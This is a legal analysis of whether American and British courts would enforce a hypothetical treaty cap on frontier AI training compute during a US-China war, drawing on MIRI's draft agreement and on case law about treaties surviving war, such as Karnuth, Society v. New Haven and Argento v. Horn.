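# Would wartime courts enforce treaty limits on frontier AI development?

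## The treaty limits at issue and what war can do to a treaty

A war between two countries does not automatically cancel the treaties between them. For two centuries judges, many of them American, have had to decide which treaty obligations survive a war, usually because someone's property or liberty depended on the answer. Governments and researchers now discuss treaties on frontier AI development, meaning the training and release of the most capable general-purpose AI models. If the parties to such a treaty went to war with each other, a judge might have to decide whether the treaty's limits still bound the government and the companies under its jurisdiction.

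No treaty in force caps the computing used to train an AI model, so no court has ruled on what war would do to such a cap. Any view of how courts would treat one has to be inferred from existing cases about land, inheritance and border crossing. One concerned whether a British missionary society kept its land in Vermont after the War of 1812, and another whether workers living in Canada could still cross freely into New York State. Those rights had little to do with how anyone fought, whereas a limit on AI training might restrain something that both sides in a war badly wanted.

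By the start of December 2026, diplomacy had produced talks and declarations but no cap on training. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders also wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this second understanding would work. Nine states and nine companies had signed the Paris Call, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but neither the United States nor China was among them.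 The Paris Call contains commitments on evaluation, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms, but no cap on training.

### The most detailed published draft

The text of an actual limit can be found only in proposals. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Its fifteen articles, published with commentary, aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt the articles does not yet exist.

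The treaty's drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the amount of arithmetic used in training instead. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total over a training run is a rough measure of its scale. Arms control agreements have used numerical limits before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

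A developer needs permission for a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the lowest of the draft's three thresholds. The state concerned must first report the run to a Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international staff, and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run before training starts. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model begins to show worrying abilities.

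The draft limits post-training, the further training that a model receives after its first long pass through the data, to 10^23 FLOP. Developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions, for example, or to reason through problems. Under the draft, any new training of a model older than the agreement also counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues chose this lower limit because developers have already published the parameters of many large models. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can forbid anyone to improve them much.

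The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, whether by a government or by a company in its jurisdiction, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. The industry already trains models well above this limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that, as of 2025, about thirty models had exceeded 10^25, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. A state that signed would be giving up a capacity its companies already had and could quickly regain.

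On its own, the cap would also loosen over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a run just under the cap three years from now would match a run 27 times larger today. They therefore also restrict some AI research and let the technical body revise the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's head can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus.

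Other states must be able to check compliance with these limits, and the draft relies on tracking hardware, since frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips. Each party has 120 days to move its larger chip clusters into declared sites, and must then update its register of them at least every 90 days. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than sixteen H100s, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at 8-bit precision and half of full speed. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP unnoticed in about a week, but reaching the ban at 10^24 would take an impractical two years.

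Owners keep their chips under this arrangement and may still run existing models on them. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements confirm that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training. Military data centers are not exempt, although the technical body may rely more on automated monitoring at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

Any party with credible information about a suspected undeclared site may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council agrees, the state concerned must open the site within 24 hours. The state has a say in choosing the inspectors and need not accept more than twenty such visits a year.

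A war between the United States and China would make some of these provisions harder to carry out than others. Either country could block every challenge inspection by withholding its consent in the council. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an inspector from the enemy state. The ban above 10^24 FLOP requires no such cooperation, because each country complies by not training above that limit. The draft has articles on withdrawal and on the use of force against a state that is building superintelligence, but none on how a war between the parties would affect the limits.

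### The model treaty

Fifteen articles and a new international body are more than the legal question needs. A simpler hypothetical agreement, the model treaty, isolates the limits that a court would have to consider. No government has proposed it, and its terms are assumptions, some of them borrowed from MIRI's draft. The parties are the United States, China and a number of other states. They accept the following:

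- A training cap. No party may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train an AI model, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so.
- A deployment limit. No party may put a newly trained model to use, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, until the model has passed a safety evaluation agreed under the treaty.
- Inspection. Each party declares its large chip clusters and admits inspectors from the other parties, both routinely and on challenge.

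The deployment limit is broader than the draft's deployment ban, which covers only superintelligence. Scher and colleagues focus on training partly because controlling the use of finished models would require more invasive monitoring. The test should still include a broader limit because a government at war may care more about using a model it already has than about starting a new training run, and a court could treat the two activities differently.

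The model treaty has no exception for armed forces. It also has no wartime-persistence clause, which would expressly keep an obligation in force during armed conflict, and no clause that releases the parties if war breaks out. Some years after it takes effect, the United States and China go to war. The other parties stay neutral. They matter because a promise made to China may also have been made to them.

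Suppose that in the second month of the war an American company prepares a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the cap, for the Department of Defense, and somebody asks a court to stop it.

### What war can do to a provision

War can leave a treaty provision in force, suspend it or terminate it. If the training cap stays in force, the company's run violates the treaty just as it would in peacetime. If war suspends the cap, the company may train above it until the suspension ends and the cap applies again. If war terminates the cap, it binds again only if the parties renew it. Without renewal, the company could continue with still larger runs even after peace returns. Older judgments often use "abrogated" or "annulled" to mean terminated.

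Many treaty promises can be suspended with little lasting effect. When a suspended tariff reduction comes back into force, importers pay the lower rate again and trade goes on much as before. But a model trained while a training cap is suspended still exists afterwards. Its developer can copy it and run it indefinitely, and the revived cap applies only to later training runs. The deployment limit might keep the new model out of use, if that limit was also revived and covered models trained during the suspension. Scher and colleagues argue that in peacetime, too, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as any further training. A gap in inspection would also be hard to repair, because chips could leave the declared sites without anyone updating the register, and inspectors would have to find them after the war.

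War's effect on a treaty provision depends heavily on how far the parties had carried it out before the war began. Lawyers call a provision executed when nothing remains to be done under it. The standard example is a completed cession of territory. Executed provisions often leave someone with a vested right, meaning a right, such as title to land, that a person or state already held before the event said to end it. An executory obligation is a promise that a party must go on performing. In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929), the border-crossing case, the Supreme Court called such obligations "promissory and prospective."

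Nearly everything in the model treaty is executory. A party complies with the training cap by continuing to refrain from large runs, and it performs its inspection duties by admitting inspectors each time they arrive. A few acts or rights could count as executed. If a state had destroyed some of its chips under the treaty before the war, that act would be complete, and no ruling on the treaty's survival would bring the chips back. The question is harder if a company's model passed its safety evaluation a month before the fighting started. The company might argue that its permission to deploy had vested. A government could answer that permission under a continuing regulatory scheme is much less fixed than title to land. No court has had to choose between those arguments for an AI model.

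The distinction between finished and unfinished provisions mattered less under an older theory, which held that war completely broke off relations between two nations. War therefore annulled all treaties between them, except those made for wartime, such as agreements on prisoners. The Supreme Court declined to apply this theory to land titles in the Vermont case in 1823. During the twentieth century, American courts began examining provisions one at a time, in *Karnuth* and in two inheritance cases, *Techt v. Hughes* (1920) and *Clark v. Allen* (1947). The 2011 draft articles of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, similarly start from the principle that armed conflict does not by itself terminate or suspend a treaty.

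A judge who considers the provisions separately can sort them using two tests from the cases. Under the intention test, the judge asks whether the parties meant the provision to bind them during a war. Under the compatibility test, the judge asks whether a court can enforce the provision consistently with the state of war and with the nation's wartime policy and safety. The tests can give different results. The parties to the model treaty might well have wanted the training cap to survive a war, since an uncontrollable AI would still be dangerous in wartime, but a judge might find that enforcing the cap would weaken the country's defense.

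Treating a treaty's provisions separately also raises the problem of severability, which is whether part of a treaty can remain in force after another part no longer applies. An American court seems very unlikely to order the government to admit Chinese inspectors to its data centers during a war with China. If the inspection provisions no longer apply, the company's opponents would have to persuade the judge that the United States had promised to respect the training cap even when it could no longer check whether China was doing the same.

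## How the question would come before a judge

An American judge cannot rule on whether a treaty survived a war until someone brings a case that depends on the answer. In the land, inheritance and border-crossing cases, people relied on treaties that gave them the rights they claimed. In *Techt v. Hughes*, Cardozo (1920) had to decide whether a treaty with Austria-Hungary was still in force because without it a woman whom the law classed as an enemy alien could not inherit her father's land in New York. The model treaty's training cap gives nobody such a right.

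In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), shipowners sued to recover a fifty-cent charge that Congress had imposed on each foreign passenger arriving by ship. They argued, among other things, that the charge violated treaties with friendly nations. Justice Samuel Miller of the U.S. Supreme Court described a treaty as primarily a compact between independent nations. If one nation breaks it, the other can negotiate, demand redress or finally go to war, but the courts can do nothing. Miller added that a treaty may also give rights to individuals, using the example of a treaty that regulates inheritance by foreigners, and that courts enforce such rights as they would enforce rights under a statute.

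The shipowners still lost because Congress can override a treaty just as it can repeal its own earlier laws. The newer statute therefore prevailed in American courts even if it conflicted with the treaties. Miller also remarked that a declaration of war "usually suspends or destroys" treaties between the nations at war. The remark did not affect the outcome, since the United States was at peace with the countries concerned.

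All three of the model treaty's limits look like parts of a compact between governments. The training cap may make a person who lives beside a data center safer, but it does the same for everyone else, and the text gives that person no legal claim of their own. In peacetime, China could protest if the United States broke its promise. If the two countries were at war, a protest would carry little weight, and only the neutral parties could still use ordinary diplomacy.

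### When a treaty is law in an American court

The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but judges directly apply only some of them. *International Law at a Crossroads* distinguishes three ideas that lawyers often conflate. A self-executing treaty creates a domestic legal obligation without a further statute. A private right belongs to an individual. A private right of action lets a private party sue to enforce an obligation. Someone seeking to enforce the training cap directly would probably need all three.

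The leading modern ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, although a 1963 convention required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply.

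The Supreme Court agreed that the international judgment bound the United States as a nation, but held that it did not bind the Texas courts. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The justices read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later, and Congress had passed no statute to carry it out. The President could not turn the promise into domestic law by himself. The Court also noted a general presumption that even self-executing treaties give individuals no right to sue.

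Someone trying to enforce the training cap could point out that it is worded more bluntly than the Charter. "No party may use more than 10^24 FLOP" is a flat prohibition, and the government needs no new statute to refrain from a training run. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also contains flat prohibitions. It is probably the closest existing parallel, since it bans an activity everywhere and provides for international inspections. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice John Roberts treated that convention as not self-executing, so it created obligations only for the states that joined it.

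The model treaty also requires each government to control the companies in its jurisdiction, but it sets no penalties and names no agency to impose them. Congress would have to supply those details, so a judge would probably hold that the training cap is not self-executing. The Senate could settle the matter by attaching a declaration when it approved the treaty. Most lawsuits would then depend on the wording of whatever statute Congress passed.

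### A developer prosecuted for exceeding the cap

Suppose Congress has made it a crime to exceed the training cap. During the war a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model for commercial customers, and the Justice Department prosecutes. The developer argues that the war ended the treaty, so the cap no longer applies.

This defendant could easily get a hearing, because anyone facing a criminal penalty can contest the charge. Carol Anne Bond, the defendant in *Bond*, spread toxic chemicals at least 24 times on a car door, a mailbox and a door knob used by her husband's lover, causing one minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged her under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court first ruled that she could argue that the charge exceeded the federal government's powers. It later decided the case in her favor based on the meaning of the statute.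 Roberts wrote that the Court did not need to settle the scope of the Convention, because prosecutors had charged her under the statute.

The developer's argument about the war could therefore be irrelevant. Curtis Bradley, a law professor, explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III* that a president who terminates an international agreement does not repeal the legislation that implements it. Only Congress can repeal a statute. But the statute stops operating if Congress expressly or implicitly made it conditional on the agreement, as it has done in some trade legislation. Bradley is discussing presidents who withdraw from agreements, but his reasoning also seems to apply when a war ends one.

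Congress could write the cap into a criminal statute in several ways:

- "No person may knowingly use more than 10^24 FLOP to train an AI model."
- "No person may knowingly train an AI model above the limit set by the treaty."
- "While the treaty is in force for the United States, no person may knowingly use more than 10^24 FLOP to train an AI model."

A ban that states the numerical limit itself would be the hardest for the developer to escape. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter follows this pattern by making it unlawful for "any person" to knowingly develop, possess or use such a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts chemicals intended for purposes it does not prohibit, but Congress changed this to purposes "not prohibited by this chapter" and listed them, including some American military purposes unconnected with chemical weapons. A judge can apply the chapter without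 deciding whether the Convention still binds anyone.

The outcome is less clear for a ban that takes its limit from the treaty. Congress has sometimes written statutes this way. The chemical weapons chapter identifies certain ingredients by referring to schedules in the Convention's annex, and the Migratory Bird Treaty Act protects birds "included in the terms of the conventions," as a D.C. Circuit opinion about mute swans recounts. A prosecutor could argue that the statute refers to the treaty only to identify a number, which can still be found there after the treaty lapses. The developer could reply that Congress meant to enforce whatever limit the United States actually owed other countries. Since courts resolve serious doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, the developer would have a reasonable chance.

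A ban that applies only while the treaty is in force would make the judge decide how the war had affected the cap. But if the war merely suspended the cap, a prosecutor might argue that the treaty remained "in force" and would resume its full effect later. Congress could avoid that argument by making the ban apply only while the United States is obliged to observe the cap.

The developer might also argue that the version with the fixed number contains an implied condition. Congress may have accepted a limit on American companies only because China accepted the same limit, and committee reports or a preamble might show this. *Bond* gives this argument some support, because Roberts read the words "chemical weapon" narrowly partly because the statute came from a treaty about warfare and terrorism. But the case was unusual, and he was trying to keep a federal statute from reaching a local assault.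 A figure such as 10^24 also leaves little room for a narrow reading. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result in *Bond* but not the reasoning, thought that even the definition of a chemical weapon was too clear for the Court to narrow.

A constitutional objection is more serious. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it. When Missouri challenged the bird statute in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld it because Congress may pass laws to carry out a valid treaty. In *Executing the Treaty Power*, Rosenkranz (2005) asks what happens to such a law once the treaty ends. It might remain valid because it was valid when Congress passed it, but judges would then be enforcing a law that Congress could no longer re-enact or amend. Or it might become unconstitutional at once, in which case a foreign government could invalidate an American statute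 by renouncing a treaty, and an enemy might do the same by starting a war.

Rosenkranz concludes from these puzzles, and from the Constitution's text and history, that Holmes was wrong and a treaty cannot enlarge the powers of Congress. No judge would have to resolve the dispute if Congress could have passed the cap without a treaty. It probably could have, because it can regulate commerce among the states, and training a commercial model on thousands of purchased chips looks like part of that commerce. The prosecutors in *Bond* had given up any argument based on the commerce power, according to the court of appeals, so the treaty power became central to the case. A government defending an AI statute would be wise to keep the commerce argument.

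A free-standing cap would therefore probably keep binding American developers until Congress repealed it, even if the United States were at war and no longer owed China anything under the treaty. But the Justice Department could decline to prosecute, so this case would arise only if the government wanted to enforce the cap against at least some developers.

### A suit to stop a government training run

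Prosecutors are unlikely to charge the company preparing a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the Department of Defense, because the government ordered the work. The challenge would have to come from someone else.

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that was caused by the conduct at issue and that a ruling could remedy. A citizen who fears that the run will produce an uncontrollable AI shares that fear with the whole population, and judges usually leave such general complaints to elected officials. A rival developer has a stronger claim to standing if it lost the contract because it refused to exceed the cap. It lost revenue, and an order against the run might give it another chance to bid.

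Even if the rival has standing, it still needs a law to enforce. A treaty cap on training does not provide one if it is not self-executing. A criminal statute may not help much either, because private parties cannot bring federal prosecutions and courts ordinarily presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government.

The rival's best route might be the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by a federal agency's unlawful action ask a court to stop it. The rival could argue that the Department had hired a company to commit a crime. That argument would be substantial if Congress had not exempted the armed forces. The government could answer that the Act does not cover military authority exercised "in the field in time of war," though a data center in Virginia may not count as "in the field." If the judge reached the merits, the treaty's survival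 would matter only if the wording of the cap statute made it relevant, as in the developer's prosecution.

The government would also invoke the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some issues to the political branches. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court held that the courts could not decide the case, but, as Broeg notes, no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress had not yet confronted the President.

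*Goldwater* does not bar judges from every dispute over whether a treaty has ended. They answered that question in the land and inheritance cases, where they could decide who owned property without telling anyone how to conduct a war. The rival developer, by contrast, would be asking a judge to halt a military program in wartime. Most judges would probably find a reason to dismiss the suit before deciding whether the training cap had survived.

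An act of Congress could strengthen or defeat the challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* discusses a statute whose sponsors wanted to stop any president from leaving NATO without the Senate's approval, and notes that it might affect a court's analysis of a challenge to withdrawal. A similar statute on the AI treaty would at least give the plaintiff an act of Congress to rely on. But Congress could also authorize larger military runs after the war began. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a statute overrides an earlier treaty that conflicts with it, so the authorization would prevail in American courts even over a self-executing cap.

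### A data center owner who resists inspection or wants chips back

An owner who refuses to admit inspectors would clearly have a personal stake in the dispute. During the war, the inspectors would probably come from a neutral party. The owner could object without relying on any right in the treaty, because property law ordinarily lets owners keep strangers out and the Fourth Amendment limits government searches of businesses as well as homes. The government would have to show its authority to enter.

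Congress could authorize American officials to inspect large chip clusters whether or not a treaty required it. A statute that admits foreign inspectors is harder to separate from the treaty because it must specify who may enter and what they may see. If the international inspections ended, that statute would no longer apply to anything. Leynov (2023) argues that when a president's notice of withdrawal makes a statute entirely moot in this way, the President may in effect have a narrow power to make law. A ban on training above a fixed numerical limit would not become moot, since developers could still obey or violate it.

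But if the neutral inspectors did arrive, and the statute gave access only to people the treaty entitled to enter, the judge could hardly avoid deciding whether the inspection provisions had survived the outbreak of war. An owner's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore more likely than the rival developer's suit to produce a ruling on the treaty itself.

A dispute over chips would start from different facts. Suppose that before the war the government had ordered owners to move their chips to declared sites, as MIRI's draft would require. After war breaks out, one owner sues to bring its chips back to its own building. The owner has title to the chips because it bought them, so its title does not depend on whether the treaty survived.

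*Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889) suggests why the owner could still lose. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese laborer who had lived in San Francisco since 1875, visited China with a certificate that entitled him to return. Congress canceled such certificates a week before his ship arrived, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his exclusion. It reasoned that ending a treaty affects future transactions but not completed ones, and that the rights that survive are those in property that its owner can sell or transfer.

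The owner's title to the chips easily meets that description. But the move to the declared site is also complete, and the end of the treaty would not by itself require anyone to reverse it. The owner is really objecting to the order to keep the chips there. If that order rests on a statute independent of the treaty, the judge can uphold it without considering how the war affected the treaty. If officials issued the order solely to carry out the treaty, the judge would have to decide whether the duty to keep chips at declared sites continued after war broke out.

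A Chinese owner might face an earlier obstacle. Under a rule that Cardozo traced to an English case of 1697, enemy nationals could sue if they remained in the country under its protection, but not if they lived in enemy territory. American courts adopted the first half of the rule during the War of 1812. A Chinese citizen living in California could probably sue for the return of chips held there, while one living in Shenzhen might have to wait until the war ended.

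### The United Kingdom

British courts would reach the statute sooner, because they have no category of self-executing treaties. The government can make treaties, but a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. A citizen who relied on the treaty alone to stop a Ministry of Defence training run would have no domestic right to enforce. In a prosecution for exceeding the cap, the judge would apply the Act of Parliament and ask whether its wording made the offense depend on the treaty. If it did not, ministers could not free developers from the cap by announcing that war had ended the treaty. Parliament would have to repeal the Act, unless another Act already let ministers set it aside.

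## Vested rights and promises still to be performed

When American judges have decided whether a treaty outlasted a war, much has depended on what the claimant already had when the war began. In the Vermont case, a missionary society had held title to its land for half a century before the War of 1812, and it kept the land. In the border-crossing case, a spinner from Ontario had only a promise, made in 1794, that British subjects could come and go freely, and was refused entry to the United States.

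### Land titles in Vermont and England

In 1761 the colonial governor of New Hampshire granted settlers a tract called New Haven, now in Vermont, in 68 shares. One share went to the Society for the Propagation of the Gospel in Foreign Parts, a charity that King William III had chartered to support clergy in the colonies. The society never took possession. In October 1794 Vermont's legislature gave the society's lands to the towns they were in, to pay for schools. In 1800 New Haven leased part of the share to William Wheeler for $5.50 a year. The society later sued to recover the land.

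The defendants argued that the War of 1812 had ended both the 1783 peace treaty, which protected British owners from confiscation, and the society's title. Justice Bushrod Washington rejected the argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Society for Propagation of the Gospel v. Town of New Haven* (1823). He pointed out that Vermont's law was void from the start, because it violated a treaty in force when the legislature passed it. Nobody had confiscated the land during the war or afterwards, so it still belonged to the society even if the treaty had since ended.

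Washington's "still more decisive answer" was that the end of a treaty cannot take away property rights that have already vested under it. He compared a treaty to a statute on inheritance. If the legislature repeals the statute, people who have already inherited under it keep what they own.

Washington turned only then to the theory that war ends every treaty between the two sides. He thought the theory was plainly wrong about treaties that set up "a permanent arrangement of territorial and other national rights," since otherwise the Americans would have had to fight for their independence and borders again. He wrote that treaties that are meant to be perpetual and cover war as well as peace are "at most, only suspended" during a war. They revive when peace returns unless the parties waive them or agree on conflicting terms.

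The society would have won without this passage, so the passage is dicta, and a later judge may decline to follow it. Washington's ruling on vested property carries more weight.

The English Court of Chancery reached a similar result in *Sutton v. Sutton* (1830), which concerned Article 9 of the Jay Treaty of 1794. The article let British subjects who held land in the United States, and Americans who held land in British territory, keep it and pass it on. Neither country would treat them, their heirs or later buyers as aliens with respect to that land. The court reasoned that a promise extending to heirs and buyers must have been meant to last whether or not the two countries stayed at peace.

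British judges had not always held this view. In 1817 the High Court of Admiralty said in *The Louis* that "treaties are perishable things" and that their obligations end as soon as hostilities begin, a remark quoted in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011).

*Sutton* goes further than protecting vested rights. A man who owned a farm in 1794 had a vested right to it, but his unborn granddaughter did not. She could inherit decades later only if the government kept treating her as though she were not an alien. The English court's reasoning protects her because of what the two countries apparently intended, so it could in principle support other long-lasting promises too.

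### The commuters at Niagara Falls

Mary Cook, a native of Scotland, lived in Niagara Falls, Ontario, and for three weeks in 1927 crossed daily into the United States to work. Antonio Danelon, a native of Italy who said he had become a Canadian citizen through his father, had commuted for more than a year. On December 1, 1927, immigration officers turned both back. Cook had lost her job by then and wanted to look for another.

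Under the Immigration Act of 1924, anyone arriving from abroad counted as an immigrant unless an exception applied. One exception covered people visiting temporarily "for business or pleasure," but a departmental regulation excluded wage labor from it. A federal appeals court overruled immigration officers and read "business" broadly, partly because a narrower reading would have conflicted with Article 3 of the Jay Treaty, which let British subjects and American citizens cross the border "at all times."

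If the War of 1812 had ended that article, the statute could not conflict with it. In *Karnuth v. United States ex rel. Albro* (1929), Justice George Sutherland of the U.S. Supreme Court took up this point first and concluded that the war had ended the article. The commuters relied on *New Haven* and *Sutton*, but Sutherland thought the land article and the crossing article dealt with "fundamentally different things." The landowners already had their rights, and those rights were by nature fixed in war and peace alike.

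The right to cross the border existed only because the treaty had created it. It depended on each country trusting the other's people not to abuse it. It was also incompatible with fighting, because an open border in wartime would allow "treasonable intercourse."

These reasons explain why the border had to close in 1812, but the treaty's promise of free crossing might still have revived in 1815. Sutherland argued that it did not, because war often leaves lasting bitterness and distrust, and nobody can know beforehand whether the peace will be friendly enough for free crossing. He quoted William Edward Hall, an English writer on international law, who accepted that war might only suspend some treaties of this kind. But Hall thought it simplest to treat them all as annulled and let the parties use the peace treaty to renew any they still wanted.

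The commuters also pointed out that the Jay Treaty declared its first ten articles "permanent," and the crossing article was the third. Sutherland replied that the word only distinguished those articles from most of the later ones, which expired after twelve years. It meant that they had no fixed term, not that they would last forever. The land article was also among the first ten, so the word applied both to a provision that survived the war and to one that did not.

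The commuters also pointed out that people kept crossing freely after 1815. Sutherland answered that the United States admitted almost everyone at the time, so Canadians would have crossed without any treaty. The government's tolerance did not show that the promise had revived. By the same reasoning, if the United States and China both stayed below 10^24 FLOP for some years after a war because they were short of chips, that would not prove that the training cap was back in force.

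Sutherland quoted the words "at all times" but never explained why they did not include times of war. A lawyer defending the training cap could try to use that omission. But the words did not keep the crossing article in force, and a similar phrase in an AI treaty would be a weak substitute for a clause saying that its limits continue in wartime.

### What the cases leave undecided

These cases do not establish a simple rule that vested rights survive a war and executory obligations are suspended until it ends, because neither American case supports the part about executory obligations. In *New Haven*, Washington discussed suspension of permanent arrangements, and his words "at most" allow for some of them to stay fully in force. In *Karnuth*, the promise was executory, and the war ended it altogether.

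Sutherland relied on the particular features of free crossing, and he warned that the law was "still in the making." He did not hold that war ends every executory obligation. In *Techt*, Cardozo had already enforced a right to inherit that had not vested when the war began, which showed that an executory promise may bind even during the war.

The International Law Commission's commentary quotes both American cases and says they could suggest that treaties are suspended for the length of a war, but that this is "no longer the line followed." The newer approach confines termination to political treaties and to those incompatible with hostilities or with national policy in wartime. Other treaties continue, though some, such as commercial treaties, may lapse or be suspended because of their nature. The Commission adds that the leading judgments are not always clear.

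Calling the training cap executory means that nobody can defend it the way the missionary society defended its land. A judge would still have to decide whether to leave the cap in force, suspend it or terminate it.

### Two fugitives from Italy

The clearest American examples of suspension come from two extradition cases after the Second World War. Extradition is a continuing duty because each country promises to hand over suspects whenever the other properly requests them.

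Tommaso Argento had lived lawfully in the United States for about thirty years when Italy asked for his return. In 1931 an Italian court had sentenced him in his absence to life imprisonment for a murder committed in 1922. Under the extradition statute, American officials could surrender him only while a treaty with Italy existed. The treaty dated from 1868, and the two countries had been in a state of war from December 1941 until their peace treaty took effect in September 1947.

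The peace treaty gave each Allied country six months to tell Italy which of their prewar bilateral treaties it wanted to "keep in force or revive." All the others would lapse. In February 1948 the US Secretary of State included the extradition treaty in the American list, but nobody sent the list to the Senate. Argento argued that the war had terminated the extradition treaty and that restoring it required a new treaty, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. His opponents conceded that a terminated treaty would need that consent, but maintained that the war had only suspended this one.

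Judge Potter Stewart, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion in *Argento v. Horn* (1957) for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. He recognized that Washington's passage on suspension was dicta, but thought nobody had questioned it since. Extradition did not fit well into either of Sutherland's groups, the provisions that survive a war and those that war annuls. Stewart wrote that if he had to decide in a vacuum, he would find it "extremely doubtful" that war automatically ended an extradition treaty.

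But Stewart also had evidence of what the two governments thought. They had agreed on a way to keep old treaties, the United States had used it for this one, and for nine years both had acted as though the extradition treaty was in force. He concluded that the war had only suspended the treaty. He admitted it was somewhat circular to hold that the countries did not need a new treaty because they had not made one.

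Vincenzo Gallina, who came to the United States in 1955, admitted taking part in armed raids in Sicily in October 1945 and March 1946, which he described as fundraising for Sicilian independence. In *Gallina v. Fraser* (1959), Chief Judge J. Joseph Smith of the US District Court for the District of Connecticut followed Stewart and found the extradition treaty "merely inoperative during war, not null and void." He distinguished *Karnuth* on the ground that extradition between countries an ocean apart gave no opportunity for "mischief." The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit adopted his reasoning on this point in *Gallina v. Fraser* (1960).

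Gallina also argued that Italy could not extradite him for robberies committed while the treaty was suspended. Smith disagreed because the treaty had to be in force when Italy made its request, not when the robberies occurred, and extradition treaties normally cover earlier crimes unless they provide otherwise.

These two cases are good evidence that a continuing duty can resume after a war without a new treaty. They are little help to someone who wants to enforce the training cap during a war. Smith thought it obvious that extradition could not take place while the countries were at war. Both judges could also look back at nine years or more of postwar government conduct, while a judge in the second month of a war would have neither that record nor a peace treaty.

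The cases show why it would matter, once the fighting stopped, whether war had suspended or terminated the training cap. If war had only suspended the cap, the government might revive it with a notice like the one sent to Italy in 1948. If war had terminated it, a minority of senators could keep the United States out of it indefinitely. Even the 1948 notice had some backing from the Senate, which had approved the peace treaty that provided for it.

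### Sorting the model treaty

All three limits in the model treaty are executory. For comparison with executed provisions, suppose the treaty also required the parties to destroy some older chips, give monitoring equipment to a neutral party and buy certain private chip clusters. The table shows what would remain to be done under each provision if war broke out after several years.

| Part of the treaty | What remains when war begins | Probable status |
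|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Each party must keep refraining from larger runs | Executory |
| Deployment limit | Each new model must pass its evaluation before use | Executory |
| Inspection | Each party must keep declaring clusters and admitting inspectors | Executory |
| Chips already destroyed | Nothing | Executed |
| Monitoring equipment already handed over | Nothing as to ownership, but someone may have to maintain it | Mostly executed |
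| Clusters already bought and paid for | Nothing | Executed, with title vested in the buyer |

Years of compliance would not turn the training cap into a vested right. If the United States had stayed below 10^24 FLOP for a decade, China would have benefited from that restraint but would own nothing as a result. Its claim would concern only what American developers did next.

A single provision may also be partly executed. If the United States had promised to destroy 100,000 chips and had destroyed 60,000 when the war began, the end of the treaty would not entitle it to replacements. The promise to destroy the other 40,000 would still be unperformed, and the war might release the government from it. Similarly, the neutral party would own the monitoring devices it had received, but an American duty to keep supplying software for them would be executory.

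Even vested title might not protect property from confiscation during a war. Washington noted in *New Haven* that nobody had confiscated the society's land during the war, so he did not have to decide whether the government could have taken it. If a Chinese company held title to chips in Virginia, the end of the treaty would not cancel its ownership, but a wartime statute on enemy property might let the government seize the chips.

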